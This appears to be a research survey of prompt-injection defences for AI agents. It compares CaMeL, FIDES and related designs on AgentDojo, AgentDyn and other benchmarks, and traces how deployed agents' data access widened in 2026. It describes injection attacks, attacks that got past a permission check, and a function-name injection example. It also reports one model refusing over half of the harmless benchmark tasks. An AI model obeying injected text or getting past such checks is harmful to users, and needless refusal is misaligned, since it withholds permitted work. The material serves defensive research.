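In SPA's memory test, enforcing the policy reduced the number of completed tasks far more than hiding data did. Costa and colleagues made a similar comparison for FIDES with more data, running each planner five times on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, with the policy checks on and off.

### FIDES with and without policy checks

With GPT-4o and no attack under way, the planners completed these shares of the tasks:

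| Planner | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary | on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variable-passing | off | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| Variable-passing | on | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES | off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

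The variable-passing planner never reads untrusted text, so its context stays trusted and the checks refuse almost none of its actions. Its rates change by less than three points, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. The ordinary planner's context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads an email or a list of transactions, so the program refuses its later payments, password changes and invitations.

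Travel is the exception. Many travel tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, as long as no private data reaches the wrong person, so the checks made no real difference to the ordinary planner. FIDES did much worse than the ordinary planner on these tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

The policy on consequential actions checked the label on the choice of tool but not the labels on the arguments, so an agent could pay an account number that the quarantined model had taken from an untrusted file. A policy that also checked the arguments' labels would stop an attacker who had changed that number, but the two planners that use variables would complete fewer tasks.

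Attacks narrow the gap because they distract an unprotected agent even when they fail. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary planner without checks completed 84% of tasks when there were no attacks and 72% under attack. FIDES with checks completed 50% in both cases. Kolluri and colleagues saw a similar effect on WASP, where every web page contains an injection. With o4-mini, an ordinary agent completed 36.1% of the Reddit tasks, while Prudentia completed 63.9% because its planner never received the injected text.

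FIDES also costs more to run than an ordinary planner with the same checks. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that with GPT-4o it cost 1.6 times as much per office task and 4.3 times as much per Slack task. Even travel tasks, the most expensive, cost only about three cents each.

### The 6.3% and the 23.7 points

Costa and colleagues write in their introduction that hiding data lowers task completion by only 6.3%, but later report that the ordinary planner did 23.7% better than FIDES. The figures differ because the first is for the model o1, which they do not name at that point, and the second is for GPT-4o. Both are differences in percentage points, averaged over the four settings, with the policy checks off.

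| Average over the four settings | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary planner, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Ordinary planner, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |

Both figures are for FIDES with its checks off, which lets some injections through, so they don't measure how much full protection reduces task completion. With the checks on, FIDES's completion rate was 34 points lower than the unprotected planner's with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1. Compared with the ordinary planner under the same checks, its rate was 8 points higher with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1.

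The stronger model, o1, recovered most of the loss that came from hiding data. But the checks then lowered its score by about 17 points, compared with 11 for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that o1 got further with tasks whose last step the policy forbids.

The averages also give the 16 banking tasks as much weight as the 40 office tasks. If every task counts equally, the gap shrinks from 6.3 points to about three, because FIDES with o1 completed more of the office tasks than the ordinary planner did (77.5% versus 70.0%).

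The number of tasks lost to isolation depends partly on which policy the designer picks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied two policies to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, with one of the benchmark's own defences also on. That agent completed 83.7% of the tasks with neither policy, 33.2% under the FIDES policy, and 62.5% under a policy based on where the data came from. The 33.2% is better compared with results for an ordinary planner under checks than with results for the whole FIDES system, because the agent lacked FIDES's planner. The second policy's higher completion rate does not by itself make it better, since an agent can also complete more tasks because its policy permits more.

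### What later tests found for CaMeL

CaMeL's published results have more than one version. Most later work cites the 2025 preprint, while *Kaer* (2026) cites the version published at a security conference in March 2026. Kolluri and colleagues cite the CaMeL and FIDES preprints together for a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo. All these results come from models that are now old.

The newest measurements, from October 2026, are by Peters-Gill and colleagues. They had every agent run CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. A language model judged the results. They removed 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, leaving 112.

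CaMeL lowered the completion rate for all five models tested, by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points, which implies an average loss of about 27 for the other three. Stronger models seem to lose less, but five models is a small sample and the trend was less regular on a second benchmark.

These agents ran with no security policies, so refused calls can't explain the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failures to committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool result showed that the task needed a step the program didn't include. In other cases a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for something close instead. The delegating agent had already written its program, so it carried on with the wrong data.

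When several agents are connected, text from one agent's tools can end up in the instructions it sends to another, whose planner then treats it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending such text through a separate channel that the second planner cannot access. This lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

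A blind planner also depends on good documentation. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result to see its format, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that reads the result before the tool has returned it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore gave every tool a full description of its output format, as CaMeL's developers had done for AgentDojo. Without these descriptions, the planner would fail at tasks it could otherwise complete.

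### AgentDyn

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on which planning everything in advance should fail. It has 60 tasks, divided equally between shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

For example, a bank may respond to a payment by saying that transactions above $500 need a one-time password, which it has just emailed to the user. The agent then has to find the email and enter the password. Or a code repository rejects an update with a message to download the latest version first. Some tasks even require the agent to do whatever a colleague requests by email.

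The tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's, averaging 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps across 1.4. Pairing them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. Li and colleagues placed injections only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page.

They tested ten defences, nine of which work with any model. The table shows results for those nine with GPT-4o and with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Completion rates are for runs without attacks.

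| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Sonnet 4.5: attacks succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 31.2% | 70.0% | 0.4% |
| Marking untrusted text | 55.0% | 27.6% | 68.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI detector | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard detector | 10.0% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
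| PromptGuard2 detector | 60.0% | 27.2% | 70.0% | 0.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |

The tenth, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to ignore injected instructions. It completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of the attacks on it succeeded.

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tried. Its perfect security score means little, since an agent that does nothing would get the same score. Tool Filter failed for a related reason. It removes every tool that the request does not seem to need, including the email tool, before the bank asks for a password. The first two detectors could not distinguish the bank's instruction from an attacker's and discarded both.

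DRIFT and Progent, which can revise their restrictions while the agent works, did better than CaMeL. But DRIFT still starts from a plan, and Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions among so many tools. A newer model did not reliably help. DRIFT completed 36.7% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 1.7% with the newer GPT-5.1, which completed 61.7% without a defence.

Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real use. Their evidence is strong for defences that depend on an early plan, but it is narrower than the conclusion suggests because they did not test FIDES, whose planner can open a variable and change its plan. The exact zero for every model may also have a partly mundane cause, such as the planner not knowing the format of a tool's output.

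The attack columns are less informative than the completion columns. Fewer than one in a hundred attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 even with no defence. Li and colleagues think newer models were probably trained on the study's standard attack wording. When they adapted the attacks to each scenario, 3.0% succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1, but they acknowledge that these attacks are still weak.

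### Six tasks or twenty

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes defences like CaMeL look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require "dynamic planning", so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. Costa and colleagues count 20 data-dependent tasks, but they use a different definition, so both counts can be right.

The two definitions agree on a request to pay the bill in a named file. Li and colleagues use it as an example of a static task because the agent can tell from the request that it must read the file and then send money. Under Costa and colleagues' definition, the request is data independent if the agent has a quarantined model to extract the amount and account number.

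They probably differ on a task like one of FIDES's worked examples, in which the user wants a room at a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The task is data dependent because no single sequence of calls is right for every rating. But both outcomes are obvious from the request, and CaMeL's planner could write an `if` to cover them. Li and colleagues ask whether some necessary action becomes apparent only after the agent has started work, and none does here.

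Costa and colleagues' group also includes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill like last month's. The agent has no details of the bill, so it should do nothing. That outcome depends on the data but requires no new plan. By contrast, a request to follow the instructions in a file should count under both definitions.

The larger number is therefore more relevant to FIDES, whose planner must learn the answer before choosing its next call. In the hotel example, the planner had the quarantined model check the rating, read the answer "true" and booked the room. If the policy checks had been on, they would have blocked the booking because the untrusted answer was in the context. The smaller number is closer to CaMeL's problem, since CaMeL can branch on an answer that its planner never sees.

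Neither benchmark shows how common such tasks are in real use. Li and colleagues wrote every AgentDyn task to need a change of plan, so CaMeL's score of zero does not indicate how well it would handle everyday requests. A further problem with AgentDojo is that new models may recognise it. In the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. They suspect that the model associates the setting with attacks.

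### Scoring with and without approvals

Kolluri and colleagues object that earlier studies in effect allowed approvals only to the unprotected agents. Their own results let us check this objection. The table gives FIDES's task completion rate minus an ordinary agent's, in percentage points. "No approvals" means that neither agent may take an action that would need approval, which for the ordinary agent rules out every consequential action.

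| Planner model | Unlimited approvals for both | No approvals for either | None for FIDES, unlimited for the ordinary agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | −15.9 | +22.3 | −21.9 |
| o3-mini | +1.8 | +25.8 | −12.4 |
| o4-mini | +5.6 | +20.4 | −16.9 |
| GPT-5 | +6.6 | +22.0 | −15.2 |

The last column shows the comparison that Kolluri and colleagues criticise, in which every model appears to complete far fewer tasks. When both agents have unlimited approvals, the loss disappears for the three reasoning models and remains only for GPT-4o. Much of the reported loss under FIDES therefore comes from the scoring.

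The middle column makes FIDES look better than it is for users who don't insist on approving every consequential action of an ordinary agent. These users get the higher completion rate with no interruptions, but accept the risk of an attack. For them, the last column is the right comparison, and switching to FIDES with no approvals would lower the completion rate by about 15 points with GPT-5. Prudentia closes this gap, since it completes 72.7% of tasks with GPT-5 and no approvals, about the same as the ordinary agent's 72.3% with unlimited approvals.

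User approval lets a blocked call go ahead, but it cannot help when CaMeL's program lacks a necessary step, because the program never makes the call and the user has nothing to approve. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a loss of 21.6 points with no policies in force, so approvals would have recovered none of it.

On AgentDyn, human help might have made more difference. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation at a new step, such as requesting a one-time password. They instructed the agents to finish without asking, so the results don't measure how much a user could have helped. A user could tell an agent that the bank's message is genuine, but a design like CaMeL would then have to plan again with that information.

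Task completion rates can only be safely compared within one paper. The ordinary GPT-4o planner completed 84% of AgentDojo tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests and 72% in Kolluri and colleagues', a larger difference than many of the effects in dispute.

### Losses that a better model can recover

Some failures clearly come from the model. GPT-4o mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls. It was able to query the quarantined model but did not do so consistently. Other failures follow from the design, so no model can avoid them.

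We can estimate the size of each group from Costa and colleagues' classification. The table compares the share of data-dependent tasks in each setting with the total loss in completed tasks between the ordinary planner without checks and FIDES with checks. We calculated the loss by subtraction.

| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Points lost with GPT-4o | Points lost with o1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
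| Office | 5.0% | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| Travel | 10.0% | 29.0 | 14.0 |
| Banking | 43.8% | 46.3 | 40.0 |
| Slack | 42.9% | 45.7 | 33.3 |

With o1, the loss is close to the share of data-dependent tasks in the first three settings and below it in Slack. With GPT-4o, the loss exceeds that share in every setting, by 11 points in the office setting and 19 in travel. A better model can recover roughly this excess, and o1 already recovers most of it. The rest of the loss should persist with any model, as long as the policy stays the same and nobody grants an approval.

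The match is only approximate, because the failed tasks are not necessarily the ones that depend on data. A planner can pass some data-dependent tasks by guessing, or by doing nothing when that is correct. And o1 failed 30% of the office tasks even without any protection, for reasons unrelated to isolation.

For CaMeL, the boundary is harder to draw. A better planner could in principle foresee many of AgentDyn's surprises. Banks often ask for one-time passwords, for example, so a planner could include a step that looks for one. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives a harder example, an agent repairing software. Each fix changes what the next error will be, so the agent cannot plan the repairs beforehand. The paper concludes that plans with branches are not a complete solution, and that general-purpose agents need to replan while they work.

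Replanning, however, lets data influence the agent's plan again, which isolation was meant to prevent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which an agent that chooses its steps as it goes can adapt to more tasks but is easier to redirect. GAAP, for example, can replan from a tool result. It did only 10% worse than an unprotected agent on AgentDyn, but an injection in a tool result can change the new plan.

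## Whether access has widened in deployed agents

A commercial agent's access can grow when its user connects more accounts, when it needs fewer approvals, or when its planner can read data that its designer used to hide from it. Companies have published descriptions, with dates, of the first two kinds of change. Only the third is a loss of the kind of isolation that the Dual LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES provide.

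### Anthropic's account

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access had since become routine, and its developers got more done with it. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, while the potential damage grew as access widened. As agents became more capable, going without them also meant giving up more. Anthropic therefore came to favour deployment wherever it could limit the damage, but in April 2026 it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the potential damage seemed too great.

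This is good evidence of rapid widening, since it comes from the company that made the decision. But it concerns power over internal systems rather than access to private data, and an agent can take down a service without reading anyone's mail. The company also gives two reasons for the decision, safer models and the growing downside of refusing access, without indicating which mattered more.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely from its launch and needed approval only to change files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic later cut the number of approval prompts by 84% by adding a sandbox, an enclosed area of the computer where the agent could work largely without asking. On 24 March, it released a preview of auto mode, which replaced most of the remaining prompts with an automatic check (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The check became the default for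 new sessions on most paid plans on 14 August, and Anthropic announced in October that most other Claude apps would follow.

Users had been loosening the rules themselves. Anthropic found that by June about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that in practice let the agent run any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Auto mode ignores the broadest user-written rules while it is on, so the new default gave the agent more freedom with some users and less with others.

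The automatic check needed more data too. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past it, Anthropic gave the check more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of Apollo's attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Whether an upload is routine or a leak can depend on who can see the repository, so the check can't reliably tell the two apart without that information.

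Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, began with tighter limits. It ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the user's own, and could reach only the folder the user had selected. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside because the whole product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved out the programs that connect the agent to local tools. These were hard to audit and broke during updates, and some needed to work with databases on the user's computer, which the virtual machine prevented. The code that the agent writes still runs inside. Both moves are exceptions to an isolating design, and the need to reach local databases is a clear case of usefulness pressure. But the virtual machine separated the agent from the rest of the computer and did not hide tool results from the planner.

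### What ChatGPT may read

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* describes OpenAI's launch of its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, when one of the company's examples had the agent look at the user's calendar and email. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that this access brought new risks. The changes of 2026 extended an existing ability to read private accounts.

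Four cases of widened access are well documented. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* covers access to bank accounts, and Digital Applied's *ChatGPT Now Personalizes From Email and Past Chats* (2026) covers access to personal history on free accounts. Fortune (2026) reported on access to text messages, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* covers the removal of a limit that had annoyed users.

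| 2026 | What ChatGPT could newly use | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| May | Balances, transactions, investments and debts | No full account numbers or control of accounts; OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days of disconnection |
| 9 June | Past chats, uploaded files and Gmail, on free accounts | The user has to connect Gmail first |
| August | Text messages on a Mac, which it can also send | Runs locally by default; reads messages only on request |
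| 28 August | Several Google accounts in one conversation | The user connects each account |

Most of these limits give the user control over the connection but do little to restrict what the model reads once it is in place. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that financial data can reveal a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships even without account numbers. The messages plugin also exposes people who never agreed to it, since only the person installing it gives permission. It meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft: it reads private messages, it takes in texts from anyone who has the user's number, and it can send replies.

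Workplace agents have similar access. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists attached files, memory, connected apps and Slack channels among the things they can read. By default, a person has to approve actions that change something, but the agent's builder can alter that setting.

OpenAI has also made it possible to reduce access. In February 2026, it announced Lockdown Mode, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI says the mode reduces the ways a prompt injection could send information out of a conversation. The mode is optional, so it helps users who already know they need it.

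### Muse and Dots

Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Paul reported for Reuters that it can act across email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps. Muse can also build its own connection to any service with a public programming interface. In Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Meta vice president Vishal Shah says that users have to get "more and more comfortable with giving it access to more" for the agent to be as helpful as possible. This is an example of usefulness pressure, applied by the company to its users.

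Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes protections against several risks. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Users decide whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user when necessary. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta limited these requests to more sensitive actions because it worried that people would approve too many by reflex.

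As of September, Meta also planned to release a version within the year that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. That would keep private data from the company but not from the model, which would still read the user's mail inside the machine. Users who worry only about the provider would have much less reason to hide data from the planner, but the encryption would not protect them against prompt injection.

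OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called Dots, three weeks after Muse. Each dot has its own cloud computer and access to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement. A dot also starts with what ChatGPT remembers about its user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. From 18 November, Dots were available in eligible business, education and healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opted out.

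On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots also gained the ability to sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI describes its earlier ChatGPT agent as stopping at login pages so that the user could take over. It advised users of that agent to connect only the apps a task needed, and to avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". Dots, by contrast, are meant to find ways to help before anyone asks, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

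OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes protections that include a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, rules that the user can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. But OpenAI gave more efficient models, rather than safety, as the reason it could widen the release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told Ortiz that the first release was small because dots used so much computing power and because OpenAI wanted to learn how people would use them.

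### Isolation in shipped products

Muse hides one kind of private data from its model. According to Meta, the agent can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them, even when the user types a password into the agent's browser. Claude Cowork similarly keeps login details outside its virtual machine. Both protections work like the variables in the Dual LLM pattern. They reduce usefulness only a little, because an agent never needs to know a password to decide what to do next. It often does need to read the text of an email to decide, and Muse reads email if the user allows it.

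Other protections check outgoing data. Sentinel does this for Muse, and Blockchain News describes a check called Safe Url that covers several OpenAI products, including its Atlas browser. If a web address would send data from the conversation to a third party, the program either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. This resembles the confidentiality policy in FIDES, but a check that recognises secrets by their wording rather than by a label could miss a paraphrase.

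Microsoft has come closest to offering information-flow labels outside the laboratory, with its experimental version of FIDES. Developers can build on it, but this doesn't show that Microsoft's own assistants use it. Microsoft says the controls for its Agent 365 agents evaluate permissions, labels and policies. But a label that controls who may open a document does not by itself control who receives answers based on it. Microsoft warns that an Agent 365 agent may have access to content that some people in a conversation aren't allowed to see, and that its replies may draw on that content unless further guardrails prevent it.

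A team at Google published CaMeL while the company was connecting its Gemini assistant to users' mail. *Connected isn't constant* cites a Google post of 14 January 2026 that describes Gemini retrieving details from emails and photos, with the connection off by default. That setting controls whether Gemini can read the mail at all, but it doesn't show whether a planner inside Gemini reads the mail directly or through a quarantined model. The same uncertainty applies to browser agents, because a company can hide tool results from a planner without announcing it.

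### Three explanations

Manus, Cowork and Claude Code all show demand for wider access, but none of them opened tool results to a planner that had been kept from reading them. That change would fit one account of wider access, in which designers isolated their agents, users found them unhelpful, and designers relaxed the isolation to meet demand. The closest match is Manus, a Meta agent that ran in the cloud and could not reach files on the user's computer. Método Viral says this greatly limited its practical use, and that a desktop app then allowed it to read and change local files. Cowork's tool connections and the permissive rules of Claude Code users also reflect demand. In all three cases, the barrier was between the agent and a computer, or between the agent and an action.

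A second explanation is that companies gave agents more access because models and safeguards improved. If so, access should grow after safety test results improve, and companies should withhold it when results are poor. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It held back Mythos Preview, and it tested auto mode against human reviewers before making it the default. It also commissioned tests from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No injection succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on, and 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it.

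OpenAI's record fits less well. In the same tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on. However, these were coding agents with a test browser, and OpenAI updated the reviewer soon afterwards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's own tests showed better resistance to injections typed directly into a prompt. For injections hidden in outside content, such as the emails an agent reads, security still depended on the permissions and controls around the model.

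The launch of Dots also fits this explanation poorly. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced Dots less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI held back one model for safety while giving an existing one much wider access. TechSpot presents Dots as a response to Muse. Three weeks is too short to develop such a product, but competition may well have influenced when OpenAI released it.

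The third explanation is that most products never isolated their planners, so there was little isolation to lose. If so, agents would have read private and untrusted text from their first release, with protections on what they do or send afterwards. Claude Code, the ChatGPT agent and Muse all fit this pattern. This is the best explanation for the planner's access to data in these products, but three agents from three companies are too few to show what the rest of the industry does.

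It does not explain why the range of connected accounts grew so quickly in 2026. Demand and better models are both plausible causes, and they are hard to separate because people want to give more work to an agent that makes fewer mistakes. The clearest evidence for demand is that Claude Code's users were removing restrictions before Anthropic changed the default. Better safeguards made it easier for Anthropic to make that change.

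### The case for narrow agents

A designer can also avoid the pressure by building an agent that needs little data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They apply it to ten kinds of agent, including a booking assistant, a résumé screener and a chatbot that answers questions about medication leaflets.

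The strictest of these designs, the action selector, lets the model choose from a set of actions but never shows it the results. For example, it could open the right page of a shop for a customer without reading the page. A more flexible design divides untrusted documents among separate models. Suppose an agent has to send this month's invoices to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is a relevant invoice, and the program then sends the files marked "yes". A malicious file could cause the model to mislabel it, so that the wrong file is sent or a real invoice is left out, but it could not change the recipient.

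Restricting an agent is harder when its job depends on the details of what strangers write. For a programming agent that uses outside code, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert the documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent then loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. Willison pointed out that an attacker might still fit a harmful suggestion into a function name, such as `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which refers to a command that deletes files.

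Some of the work OpenAI advertises for Dots, such as noticing an unexpected increase in an internet bill, would suit a narrow agent. A quarantined model could extract the amount from each bill, and ordinary code could compare it with last month's and alert the user. The planner would not need to read the bill, and a false amount would at worst cause a missed or needless alert. Finding and negotiating a better deal would require much more reading.

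A general assistant that looks for ways to help is harder to restrict. CaMeL's planner works from the user's request, but an assistant meant to find tasks in the user's mail has no request to plan from. Gmail-triggered tasks in ChatGPT are a compromise. The user writes the instructions in advance and can limit the trigger by sender or subject, but an incoming email determines when the task runs. A narrow agent could use the same arrangement with a fixed set of actions, but it would miss whatever the user had not thought to ask for, which is what Dots and Muse promise to provide.
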